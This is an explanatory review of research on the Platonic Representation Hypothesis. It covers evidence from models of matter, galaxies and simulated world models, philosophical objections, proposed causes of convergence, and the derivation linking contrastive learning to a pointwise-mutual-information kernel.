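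Even raw data reflects human perception. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that ordinary photographs record only the wavelengths people can see, roughly 380 to 780 nanometres, and that JPEG compression discards details people tend not to notice. Training methods may also add to the similarity between models. For example, contrastive training spreads vectors evenly over a sphere, which could make separately trained models easier to map onto each other regardless of what they represent.

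If the agreement comes from shared human data, models trained on the same dataset should be the most alike. If it comes from the world, models should also agree about things that people have neither described nor photographed, and more accurate models should agree more. Researchers have looked for these patterns in models of matter, observations of galaxies and simulated environments.

### Molecules, materials and proteins

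*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some take molecules as strings of text, others take the three-dimensional coordinates of atoms, and others take proteins as amino-acid sequences or as structures. The test inputs came from two databases of molecules, two of materials and one of proteins. The main measure was CKNNA, which lies between CKA and neighbour overlap. The researchers also used distance correlation, which is a global measure, and two measures of how much information a representation contains.

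Text-based and coordinate-based models of small molecules had clearly similar representations, though less similar than those of coordinate-based models were to each other. This is a good test because the two inputs contain nearly the same information. The text records which atoms are bonded, and the molecules in this database are so close to their lowest-energy shapes that the bonds largely determine the coordinates. So the remaining difference is hard to attribute to missing information, unlike the gap between pictures and captions.

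Protein sequence models and protein structure models were almost twice as similar to each other as the most similar models of small molecules. People did not write these sequences, so human description can't explain the agreement. However, two model families, ESM3 and ProstT5, were trained on both sequences and structures, which may explain part of the agreement.

Edamadaka and colleagues also found that, on 1,000 materials from the OMat24 database, models that predicted energies more accurately were more similar to the most accurate model, UMA Medium. But UMA Medium and many of the other models had trained on OMat24, which would make a model both more accurate on these materials and more like UMA Medium. The same trend appeared within families of models that differ mainly in size, which is better evidence because the training data is the same within each family.

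Shared data clearly affects how similar models are. Models of different designs trained on the same dataset were more alike than models of the same design trained on different datasets. In an earlier version of the paper, covering 49 models, the researchers named the training dataset as the dominant influence and called the similarity between models with different kinds of input "modest" for molecules and materials. The energies in these datasets also come from density functional theory, an approximate method, so models could agree because they learned its errors as well as the behaviour of matter.

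Li and Walsh (2025) described each atom by its relation to a fixed set of reference atoms and found a consistent geometry across seven models that predict the forces between atoms (*Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*). Kakar's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* presents this as different models independently learning the same chemical patterns. But Li and Walsh note that such models train on overlapping sets of chemicals, so they are only partly independent.

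#### Agreement on unfamiliar molecules

Edamadaka and colleagues then gave the models molecules from OMol25, which are unlike the materials most of them had trained on. The models made larger errors and agreed less about which molecules were close neighbours, but by global measures they became more alike. Nearly all had collapsed onto similar representations that contained little information about the molecules. The models now clustered by architecture instead of by training dataset.

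High similarity can mean that models have learned the same facts or that they miss the same ones, just as two broken thermometers agree perfectly if both always show 20 degrees. Telling these cases apart requires a separate measure of accuracy.

Accurate models can also disagree. MACE-OFF, which trained on small molecules, predicted their energies well but was only weakly similar to the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it learned a solution that works only locally, and they point out that Orb V3, a family at the centre of the cluster, does much better on a broader chemical benchmark. This supports their reading, but it also fits the simpler explanation that MACE-OFF trained on different data.

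### Galaxies through different instruments

Astronomy provides an outside check on what models share, because astronomers have their own estimates of the properties of galaxies. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven families of models on images from three telescope surveys and on spectra, which record a galaxy's brightness at each wavelength. Only two of the families had learned mainly from astronomical data, and the rest had learned from ordinary images, video or text.

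The researchers trained linear predictors on each model's vectors to estimate three properties of 45,000 galaxies: redshift (how much the light has stretched, which indicates distance), the mass of the stars, and the rate of star formation relative to that mass. The estimates were more accurate for larger models. The researchers compared this accuracy with neighbour overlap and CKA, both corrected for chance.

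Within model families, neighbour overlap rose with accuracy (correlations of 0.68 to 0.72), while CKA showed no significant trend. Models that predicted galaxies' physical properties better also shared more neighbours with Specformer, a network that takes only spectra as input, and this held after controlling for model family and size. An image of a galaxy looks nothing like its spectrum, so the agreement must come largely from the galaxies, which makes this some of the best evidence against the shared-data explanation. Comparisons between two telescopes' images are weaker evidence, because both show the same galaxy's shape and the researchers converted even infrared images into the three-colour format made for human eyes.

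Model size was a less reliable predictor of alignment. An early version by Duraphe, Smith and colleagues reported that alignment generally rises with model size. In the revised version, neighbour overlap rose with size in 60 of 96 comparisons: 51 of 69 outside the DINOv3 family, but only 9 of 27 within it. The smaller DINOv3 models had learned to imitate one large model. The larger of them were more like that teacher and less like other families, although their physical predictions were as good or better. Borrell and colleagues left DINOv3 out of the later tests, so the correlations with accuracy don't cover the clearest exception to the size trend.

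#### The same neighbours but useless predictions

*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving some of the same researchers, tested whether models represent physical properties in the same way for different telescopes. It examined every layer of 36 models. In all 139 comparisons between surveys, neighbour overlap was above chance in at least one layer, even after a correction for searching through the layers.

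For the 31 models where it was possible, they then trained a linear predictor of redshift on one telescope's images and applied it unchanged to the other's. The predictor worked on images from the telescope it was trained on, with an average $R^2$ of 0.50. On the other telescope's images, $R^2$ was negative for every model, with a median of −1.43, so the predictions were worse than always guessing the average redshift. Models with higher neighbour overlap did not transfer significantly better.

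This test is very strict. If switching telescopes shifted all of a model's vectors by the same amount, the distances between the galaxies' vectors would stay the same, but the predictor could still fail. The result therefore shows that similar geometry is no substitute for checking that a prediction works, but it doesn't show that the shared geometry has nothing to do with physics.

Two further findings count against a simple Platonic reading. Most of the neighbour overlap remained after the researchers removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, so these properties can't explain much of what the models share. Larger models also did not have higher maximum alignment once the researchers accounted for vector length, survey and architecture.

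### World models in simulated environments

In robotics, a world model is a network that predicts how its surroundings will change after an action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether world models converge when they learn the same environment from different visual features. The five simulated tasks included steering through a maze, pushing an object and handling a rope. Each world model received features from a vision model whose weights did not change: DINOv2, SigLIP, MAE or the older convolutional network ResNet.

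They measured neighbour overlap with a fixed reference, the predictor for the smallest DINOv2 after ten rounds of training. Predictors based on SigLIP and MAE became more similar to it in most tasks. Some of the similarity was already present in the vision models' features. The first round of training usually reduced it, but it often rose again by the tenth, so learning to predict the environment seems to create some agreement of its own. Further training up to round 50 did not steadily increase the similarity.

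The predictor based on ResNet stayed the least similar. It also planned badly in most tasks, as the hypothesis would predict, but it succeeded in 76% of maze trials, slightly more than the predictors based on the three larger DINOv2 models. So it could solve this task without having a geometry like theirs.

Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only the small networks that connected them. The table shows how often the combined predictor reached its goal in two navigation tasks.

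| First half | Second half | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

In Wall, combinations that began with MAE almost never worked. Li and colleagues attribute this to MAE's weaker planning in that task, but the complete MAE predictor succeeded more than half the time, so its first half must have contained useful information that the other predictors could not use.

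The predictors in these experiments were trained without human language, although SigLIP learned from captioned images. The experiments can't show whether the agreement comes from the world or from shared data, because all the predictors had the same design and learned from the same simulations. A stronger test would be to train the predictors on different recordings of the same environment.

### What a representation is about

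Agreement between models may also leave open what their representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue this using the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about dogs-or-badly-lit-horses, and someone who takes the horse for a dog makes no mistake. Since people do make such mistakes, something besides causes must determine what a state is about.

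The same difficulty applies to kernels. Two vision models might group photographs of dogs together because they track dogs, a combination of fur and four legs, or whatever people tend to label "dog". If these always occur together in the test pictures, tracking any of them can produce the same kernel, and a higher similarity score won't show which one each model tracks.

One response in philosophy is that a state's content is determined by its function, meaning how the rest of the system uses it. Landau and Keren favour the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning from success and failure can create such functions, so a system doesn't need an evolutionary history. They recommend studying which parts of a network use a representation and for what. Experiments that insert one language model's state into another model begin to do this, because they show that later layers use the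 state to retrieve an answer.

Landau and Keren also cite the chance-corrected reanalysis as a sign that the reported convergence may be partly spurious. This is their weaker argument, because the correction barely changed the neighbour-overlap trend that the 2024 paper relies on.

### Dragons and the meaning of "reality"

Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share structure but deny that this structure represents the fundamental level of reality. They take no position on whether the shared structure is growing, is accurate, or is becoming more accurate, which they treat as separate questions.

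Dragons are their simplest counterexample. The word "dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster" in English, its translation has similar neighbours in Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. The structure is the same, but there are no dragons for it to represent. Other words, such as "hot" and "cold", describe how things seem to us. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in room-temperature water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one.

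They also use a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. "Grue" looks artificial beside "green", but if we also define "bleen" by swapping the two colors, we can define "green" in terms of "grue" and "bleen" just as easily. Concepts that seem basic to us may therefore not match the basic divisions of the world, even if every model shares them.

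In their own explanation, human experience is the common cause. Mountains and trails occur together in the world, so people experience, write about and photograph them together. Models then learn the same pattern from both text and images.

Supporters of the hypothesis can reply that "reality" means only the joint distribution of the events behind the data. Huh and colleagues allow an event to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning, so someone telling a story about a dragon can be an event. Landau and Keren recognise this weaker reading, but they point out that Huh and colleagues also connect their view to convergent realism, the claim that theories approach the truth.

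The modest reply answers the objections about dragons and fundamental reality, but it also weakens the hypothesis. If the events include people telling stories and repeating mistakes, a perfect model of human culture, including its errors, would satisfy the hypothesis, which would then no longer be an alternative to the shared-data explanation. To defend the more interesting claim, supporters need evidence that models agree about things human experience did not shape, so protein sequences and galaxy spectra are more relevant than captions.

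### Should larger models hallucinate less?

Huh and colleagues predicted that if scale brings language models closer to an accurate model of reality, larger ones should hallucinate (make false statements) less. This prediction requires future training data to be diverse and lose little information about the world. They also expected larger models to still reproduce the biases in their data, but exaggerate them less.

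The prediction about bias exposes a weakness in the one about hallucination. A model that reflects its data accurately will reflect the errors in it too. If thousands of web pages repeat a false claim, converging on the distribution of web text won't lead a model to reject it.

The studies of 2025 and 2026 described above cast doubt on each step of the argument, although they did not count false statements. Scale did not reliably increase agreement, since the larger models in the 2026 galaxy study were no more aligned than the smaller ones. Agreement also did not guarantee accuracy for the models of matter on unfamiliar molecules. The state transfers by Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model can store a fact but fail to recall it.

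If larger models hallucinate less, that alone would not confirm the hypothesis, because larger models can also memorise more facts. As with the 2024 benchmark scores, a better test would compare models of similar size and training that differ in alignment.

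## Three proposed reasons why models would converge

Shared human data could make models alike, but Huh and colleagues propose three other causes, all of which come from training itself. Training searches a family of functions $\mathcal F$ for the one with the lowest average error plus any penalty for complexity:

$$f^*=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{dataset}}\big[\mathcal L(f,x)\big]+\mathcal R(f)$$

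Here $\mathcal L$ is the error on a training example $x$, and $\mathcal R$ is the penalty, which may be explicit or a side effect of the training method. Each proposed cause corresponds to a different part of the formula. More data and tasks make a low error harder to reach, larger networks enlarge $\mathcal F$, and $\mathcal R$ represents the tendency towards simple solutions.

### More tasks leave fewer solutions

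According to the multitask scaling hypothesis, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that do many tasks have less room to differ. Rosa Cao and Dan Yamins had made a similar point about comparing neural networks with brains. Under their contravariance principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions. Huh and colleagues also count each training example as a constraint, and they treat text prediction as many tasks in one.

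Suppose pictures vary in shape, colour, size and texture, and a representation either records each attribute or leaves it out. There are 16 possible representations, and each new task rules out half of those that remain.

| Tasks | Representations left | Attributes on which two random picks differ, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 2 |
| Name the shape | 8 | 1.5 |
| Also name the colour | 4 | 1 |
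| Also judge the size | 2 | 0.5 |
| Also name the texture | 1 | 0 |

Agreement rises here because each task adds something that all the remaining representations must share. Other constraints can reduce the number of solutions but make the remaining ones less alike. For example, on a road with nine lanes, two different lanes are 3.3 lanes apart on average. If a fallen tree blocks lanes 3 to 7, the four open lanes are 5 apart on average. If a longer tree blocks lanes 2 to 8, only lanes 1 and 9 stay open, and they are 8 apart.

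*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that recurrent networks trained on the same task with identical settings found qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of classes.

A new task may also not rule out any representations. For example, a network that can name the month from a photograph can use the same representation to name the season.

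The counting argument is weakest for models with different tasks, which is the case that matters most for the Platonic hypothesis. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) point out in *Contravariance Theory* that contravariance concerns two solutions to the same task, while the Platonic hypothesis concerns solutions to different tasks that arise in the same world. They expect much closer agreement when the task is the same.

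For example, suppose that of the four attributes, a vision model's tasks require colour and texture, and a language model's tasks require shape and size. Each model then has four possible representations, but the only one they share records all four attributes. If each model ends up with one of its four at random, the two will differ on two attributes on average, the same as if neither had any tasks. Agreement becomes certain only once both models need all four attributes. Huh and colleagues expect general-purpose models to move in that direction, but their argument gives no estimate of how many tasks this would take.

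#### Harder tasks and overlapping tasks

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the contravariance principle on recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one moment to the next. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks. In one, a network had to remember the last signal on each of several channels, and adding channels made the task harder. For each version of a task, they trained 50 networks from different random starting points and stopped training at a fixed error, so all the networks performed about equally well.

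As the tasks became harder, the networks' dynamics (how their internal states change over time) became more alike in all four tasks, while their weights became less alike. This is good evidence for contravariance, but it doesn't directly support the Platonic hypothesis, which is about how a model arranges its inputs. When Huang and colleagues compared static representations instead of dynamics, task difficulty and the other factors they varied did not have the same effects.

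Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, varied how much two networks' tasks overlap. They gave each picture one of 8 shapes, one of 10 digits and one of 10 colours. Both networks saw the same pictures, but the labels depended on each network's task. At the lowest overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each learned to name two attributes, one of which was the same for both. At the highest, both learned to name all three.

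In nearly all the experiments, which also included language models, models whose training tasks overlapped more had more similar representations, as measured mainly by CKA. More overlap in training examples had the same effect, and similarity was highest when both kinds of overlap increased together. These results support shared tasks and shared data as causes of similarity.

They don't isolate the effect of having many tasks, though. In the relabelled pictures, the number of classes rose from about 10 to 800 as the overlap increased, so the tasks became harder and more alike at the same time. A cleaner test would compare a pair of networks that both name only the shape with a pair that both name all three attributes. The two networks in each pair would have the same task, and only the difficulty would differ between pairs.

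### Larger networks and the best representation

The capacity hypothesis holds that bigger models are more likely to converge on a shared representation. It assumes that some representation is best for the usual training objectives, and that models have enough data and good enough training to approach it. A small model may be unable to produce that representation, so two small models can learn different approximations of it. A larger model is more likely to be able to produce it. If different objectives have similar optima, models trained on them would also end up with similar representations.

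Huh and colleagues introduce the optimum with the word "suppose", and much depends on whether there is only one. Take a network that must recognise cows from two cues, the shape of the animal and grass in the background. In the training photographs the cues always occur together. Each cue is 1 if present and 0 if not, and the output should be 1 for a cow:

$$\text{output}=w_1\cdot\text{shape}+w_2\cdot\text{grass}$$

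A small network that can use only the shape has one solution, $w_1=1$, while a larger network that can use both cues has infinitely many, because any two weights that add up to 1 work. Two large networks could rely on entirely different cues, so extra capacity alone can make models less alike.

Experiments that change only the size of a network mostly favour the hypothesis. Kornblith and colleagues found in 2019 that networks trained from different starting points were more similar to each other when they were wider. Huang and colleagues found that widening recurrent networks made them more alike in their dynamics, weights and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

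To get this result, Huang and colleagues had to hold the strength of feature learning constant across network sizes. Wide networks can often solve a task with the random features they start with, while narrower ones have to learn new features. They note that in standard recurrent networks, extra width can weaken feature learning and make the dynamics less alike. They also compared only networks trained on the same task, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether different objectives have a common optimum.

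#### Training objectives

Evidence on different objectives comes from Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. They asked whether two models that are similar on one set of images are also similar on another:

1. Take 64 vision models and 23 image datasets, including everyday photographs, flowers and medical images.
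2. On each dataset, compute CKA for every pair of models.
3. For every two datasets, correlate the two lists of CKA scores.

The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset therefore tended to be relatively similar on others, with many exceptions.

The training objective affected this consistency most. Relationships were most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, and least consistent between models trained on labels and models trained on captioned images. Architecture and model size mattered less, and size did not matter in Mahner and colleagues' comparison of 162 vision models.

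Models trained on captioned images were the most similar to each other, while self-supervised models were less similar, but how similar they were stayed consistent from one dataset to the next. Some of the apparent effect of the training objective may come from the data, since models with different objectives also differed in their training data. For example, only models trained on captioned images had learned from the largest datasets.

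Ciernik and colleagues also checked whether models that perform equally well have similar representations. On datasets with a single theme, such as flowers, they generally did, and no two accurate models were dissimilar. On ImageNet, which is much broader, many pairs of accurate models were dissimilar. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs contain more context, which gives models more ways to succeed.

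The ImageNet result is hard to reconcile with a single best representation. It also seems to conflict with contravariance, since a broad task should leave fewer solutions than a narrow one. But it does not test contravariance directly, because each comparison used the same 64 models and changed only the images.

### Simple solutions

Two models that give identical outputs can still differ internally. Huh and colleagues raise this problem, asking what would stop a billion-parameter model from detecting dogs in a needlessly complicated way. Their answer is the simplicity bias hypothesis, which holds that deep networks tend towards simple fits to the data and that "the bigger the model, the stronger the bias". Some of this bias comes from explicit penalties such as weight decay, which discourages large weights, but Huh and colleagues argue that networks favour simple solutions even without them.

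The hypothesis has a lot to explain, because networks with identical outputs can have very different kernels. Suppose a network represents three items as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.2). The first item's nearest neighbour is the second, at a distance of 1. A second network stores the first entry twice, giving (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1.2), and its later layers give each copy half the original weight. The outputs are the same, but the first item's nearest neighbour is now the third, because the second is now at a distance of 1.41. Yamins and Nayebi show that such duplicates can make RSA and CKA differ arbitrarily between networks that do the same thing.

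A preference for simplicity could leave only one solution, but only if "simple" has a fixed meaning. In the cow example, a penalty on the squares of the weights gives $w_1=w_2=\tfrac12$, so all networks would agree. A penalty on the number of cues used gives either shape alone or grass alone, which are equally simple but share no cues. Grass alone also fails on a cow at the beach, so the simplest fit to the training data may represent the world poorly.

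The simplest solution also depends on a network's building blocks. A single neuron can produce a mirror-symmetric function if it computes a bell curve, which has the same value at $x$ and $-x$. A network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, needs at least two neurons. Similarly, a repeating wave takes one sine neuron but many ReLUs. The simplest solution for one architecture may be complicated for another, but Huh and colleagues' hypothesis requires different architectures to converge.

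#### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same output but have very different internal structures. The first produces a picture that looks like a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by viewing 15 at a time and choosing the parents of the next generation. Each picture is the output of a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour.

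Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into standard layers, then trained a copy of this architecture, starting from new random weights, to reproduce the picture. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. The new network's picture was effectively identical to the original.

The network's only input is a position, so Kumar and colleagues could display each neuron's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the SGD network, the skull became symmetric only at the final output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, while the same kind of change in the SGD network distorted the picture.

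Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's representation "fractured", because separate parts of the network handle what could be one regularity, and "entangled", because features that should be independent change together. A rotation could make a tidy representation look disordered, so they also examined the SGD network along its main directions of variation and changed its weights in random directions, but the disorder remained. They found similar results for two other Picbreeder pictures and for SGD networks made of ReLUs.

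This is strong evidence that SGD can miss a simple solution even when the architecture allows one. It is weaker evidence against convergence, because the comparison is between evolution and SGD, and two SGD networks might be disorganised in similar ways. Each network also produces only one image and is tiny by modern standards, whereas Huh and colleagues expect the simplicity bias to be strongest in large models.

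#### Adding and removing a bias

Huang and colleagues tested simplicity more directly by adding penalties for complexity to the training objective. One penalty favoured weight matrices with few independent directions, and another favoured matrices in which most weights are zero. Both made separately trained networks more alike in their dynamics, weights and behaviour. Favouring simplicity can therefore produce agreement if all the networks are trained with the same measure of it.

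*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which a penalty pushed new networks away from the solutions earlier networks had found. The new networks solved the same tasks with different geometry and dynamics, and sometimes did better than the earlier ones on unfamiliar inputs. The tasks therefore did not require the usual solution, although ordinary training tended to produce it.

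None of these experiments tests whether the bias toward simplicity grows with model size. The closest evidence is that Huang and colleagues' wider networks were more alike. A stronger bias could explain this, but so could random differences between neurons averaging out in a wide network.

### Shared attributes and less noise

The capability trend may have a more ordinary cause, which is that stronger models have usually seen more data and so have less noisy representations. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, build this idea into a statistical model. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network's vector for an input is roughly a weighted sum of directions, one for each of the input's attributes:

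$$f(X)=A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M(X)\big)+\eta$$

$Z(X)$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which attributes the input $X$ has. $M(X)$ gives each attribute a weight, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of $A$ are the directions the model uses for the attributes, and $\eta$ is noise. Only $Z$ is the same for all models. The objective and architecture affect $A$ and $M$, and more training data reduces $\eta$. If the noise is small and the directions are nearly perpendicular, inputs that share many attributes will be neighbours in every model, even if the exact distances differ between models. This would explain the pattern behind the Aristotelian hypothesis.

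To test the shared part, Bangachev and colleagues compared 30 representations of captioned photographs from COCO, taken from 24 image, text and multimodal models. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each representation. This small network rewrites every vector as a combination of a few features (32 to 128 out of 16,384). Neighbour overlap was usually higher for these sparse features than for the original vectors, especially between models of different modalities. Most exceptions were pairs within one modality.

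The result fits the idea that models share a list of attributes. However, Bangachev and colleagues discarded features that were active for more than 10% of the inputs, and removing these common features could by itself change which items are neighbours. Even just subtracting each model's average vector and rescaling the results raised the overlap for every pair.

Measured alignment also depends on the test data. Bangachev and colleagues gave common English words to language models and text embedding models, and measured their agreement on 500 words at a time, from the most frequent to the least. The models agreed more about frequent words, with alignment falling roughly linearly as $1/\sqrt{f}$ increased, where $f$ is the frequency of the words. Statistical noise follows a similar pattern, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. A word that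 is 100 times rarer would have about ten times as much noise. The pattern remained when they used only words that every model treats as a single token, or only one part of speech, such as nouns.

They then used the models' properties to predict the alignment of all 435 pairs. Alignment within a pair increased with the amount of text or images seen by the model with less training data, and it was higher when the older model was more recent. One would expect this if the noisier model limits how closely the two agree.

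The rise in alignment with model size may come partly from larger training sets, rather than from larger models' wider choice of functions or stronger preference for simple ones. The regression can't distinguish these explanations, because larger models tend to be newer and trained on more data, and the models tested had at most 4 billion parameters. Training networks of several sizes on one dataset, and networks of one size on different amounts of data, would separate the effects of size and data.

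## The co-occurrence kernel as the proposed endpoint

Tasks, capacity and simplicity may explain why models become alike, but they don't determine what the models converge on. Huh and colleagues propose a specific endpoint, a representation in which the inner product of two vectors equals the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the things they stand for, plus a constant. PMI is the logarithm of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

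$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Treating the co-occurrence kernel as the endpoint gives "a statistical model of reality" a precise meaning. It also allows a proof, only for an idealised world, that models of different modalities reach the same kernel. Huh and colleagues call PMI "just one concrete candidate" for the endpoint and note that other assumptions could lead to other candidates.

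### An idealised world

The world in the proof is a sequence of discrete events. A camera turns each event into an image, and a writer turns it into a sentence. Both mappings are one-to-one, so either the image or the sentence is enough to identify the event.

Some events tend to occur close together in time. The co-occurrence probability of observations $a$ and $b$ adds up all the ways of finding them at most $T$ steps apart:

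$$P(a,b)\;\propto\sum_{|t-t'|\le T}\Pr(X_t=a,\;X_{t'}=b)$$

A contrastive learner classifies pairs of observations as positive or negative. Positive pairs come from nearby moments, and negative pairs combine two observations at random. The learner maps each observation to a vector and scores each pair by the inner product of its two vectors.

### From classifying pairs to PMI

The best possible scores follow in a few steps:

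1. Let $p$ be the share of positive pairs in the training data. The pair $(a,b)$ then turns up as a positive pair with probability $p\,P(a,b)$ and as a negative pair with probability $(1-p)\,P(a)P(b)$.
2. The odds that a given pair $(a,b)$ is positive are the ratio of these two numbers.
3. The logarithm of the odds is $\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)+\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. The learner converts its score $s$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Its expected error is lowest when this equals the true probability, which happens when $s$ equals the log odds.
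5. The score is an inner product, so the best learner has $\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)+c$, with $c=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

InfoNCE, another common contrastive objective, trains the learner to pick the true neighbour of an observation $a$ from a set that also contains several random candidates. The best scores are again PMI plus an offset. The objective alone allows a different offset for each $a$, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change the choice. But inner products and PMI are both symmetric, so the offset must be the same for all observations.

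One-to-one observations then connect the modalities. Two images co-occur exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do the two matching sentences. If $x$ stands for images, $y$ for sentences and $z$ for events, then

$$\langle f_X(x_a),f_X(x_b)\rangle-c_X=\mathrm{PMI}(z_a,z_b)=\langle f_Y(y_a),f_Y(y_b)\rangle-c_Y$$

The vision model and the language model end up with the same kernel, apart from a constant, without either having received the other's data. The constant doesn't affect distances, because it cancels:

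$$\lVert f(a)-f(b)\rVert^2=\log\frac{P(a,a)\,P(b,b)}{P(a,b)^2}$$

The link between inner products and PMI was already known from word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. According to *InfiniteWalk* (2020), Levy and Goldberg proved that word2vec, a method for learning such vectors, implicitly factors a table of PMI values shifted by a constant. Their proof assumes the vectors have at least as many entries as there are words.

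### Light rain, heavy rain and sunshine

Suppose the world has three events: light rain (1), heavy rain (2) and sunshine (3). With the invented co-occurrence probabilities below, each kind of rain has a total probability of 0.325 and sunshine has 0.35. The last column is for a language with one word for both kinds of rain.

| Pair | Co-occurrence | Expected by chance | PMI | PMI with one word for rain |
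|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with 1, or 2 with 2 | 0.18 | 0.106 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 1 with 2 | 0.12 | 0.106 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 1 with 3, or 2 with 3 | 0.025 | 0.114 | −1.52 | −1.52 |
| 3 with 3 | 0.30 | 0.123 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

No vectors have exactly the inner products in the fourth column. The vector for light rain would need a length of $\sqrt{0.53}=0.73$ and the one for sunshine a length of $\sqrt{0.90}=0.95$. The inner product of two such vectors can't be lower than −0.69, but the table requires −1.52.

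Adding a constant of at least about 0.47 to every entry solves this. At 0.47, the points fit in a plane, with light rain at (0.89, 0.45), heavy rain at (0.89, −0.45) and sunshine at (−1.17, 0).

However, the training objective may not allow that constant. In the derivation above, $c$ depends on the share of positive pairs, and a constant of 0.47 requires at least 62% of the pairs to be positive. With fewer, the learner can only approximate the PMI table. InfoNCE avoids the problem because it does not fix the constant.

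In the language with one word for rain, that word co-occurs with itself with probability 0.60, compared with 0.42 by chance, so its PMI with itself is 0.35. This value replaces both 0.53 and 0.13, and the two views no longer match. The language model can't distinguish light rain from heavy rain, but the contrast between rain and sunshine is unchanged. Lossy descriptions can therefore produce coarse agreement without fine agreement, which is the pattern Koepke and colleagues found in large galleries.

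### When the vectors exist

For some worlds, no constant is large enough. If two events mostly alternate, like the tick and tock of a clock, each might co-occur with itself with probability 0.1 and with the other with probability 0.4 in each order. Their squared distance would then have to be $\log(0.01/0.16)$, or about −2.8, which is impossible because a squared distance can't be negative.

Huh and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the world is smooth enough. Suppose there are $N$ events, and the PMI of any two different events lies between $\log\rho$ and $\log\rho+\delta$ and is never above zero. Suitable vectors then exist if every event satisfies

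$$\mathrm{PMI}(z_i,z_i)\;\ge\;N\delta+\log\rho$$

Every event must therefore co-occur with itself much more than with other events, and all pairs of different events must be about equally related.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" calls its conditions "mild" in the main text but calls this one "somewhat strict" in the appendix. A rough calculation suggests that it is stricter than that. Among 1,000 events, at least one has a probability of 0.001 or more, so its PMI with itself can't exceed $\log 1000$, or 6.9. If $\rho$ is 0.5, $\delta$ can be at most 0.0076. Co-occurrence, relative to chance, would then vary by less than 1% across all pairs of different events. Dogs would be about as closely related to jellyfish as to wolves, so the kernel would contain little information about how different events are related.

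The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The weather example violates it, since light and heavy rain have a positive PMI, yet suitable vectors still exist. Huh and colleagues also note that models can converge without representing PMI exactly, so they expect a weaker condition would be enough.

Real text seems to fail even the basic requirement that adding some constant to every PMI value gives a table that vectors can reproduce exactly as their inner products. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, counted co-occurrences of the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia and normalised the counts in a way that approximates PMI. Such vectors exist only if the table has no negative eigenvalues, but this one had about as many negative as positive ones. Adding a constant to every entry can eliminate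 at most one negative eigenvalue. The eigenvalues clustered around zero, however, so vectors might still approximate the table well.

Vector length is another obstacle. Bangachev and colleagues note that representations have at most about 4,096 entries, while a PMI table for real data would cover billions of items. Vectors that short can approximate the table only if a few thousand directions account for most of it, and Bangachev and colleagues know of no evidence that they do.

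### Colours in pixels and in words

Huh and colleagues tested their account on colours. For the visual side, they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels (at most four pixels apart) from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They sorted the colours into bins and computed the PMI of every pair of bins. They treated high PMI as a short distance and looked for the three-dimensional layout of the colours that best reproduced the distances.

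For language, they put each of 20 English colour words into three short sentences and averaged the resulting vectors. They did this separately with RoBERTa, which learned to predict hidden words, and SimCSE, which has a contrastive objective. The distances between the averaged vectors gave two more layouts, one for each model.

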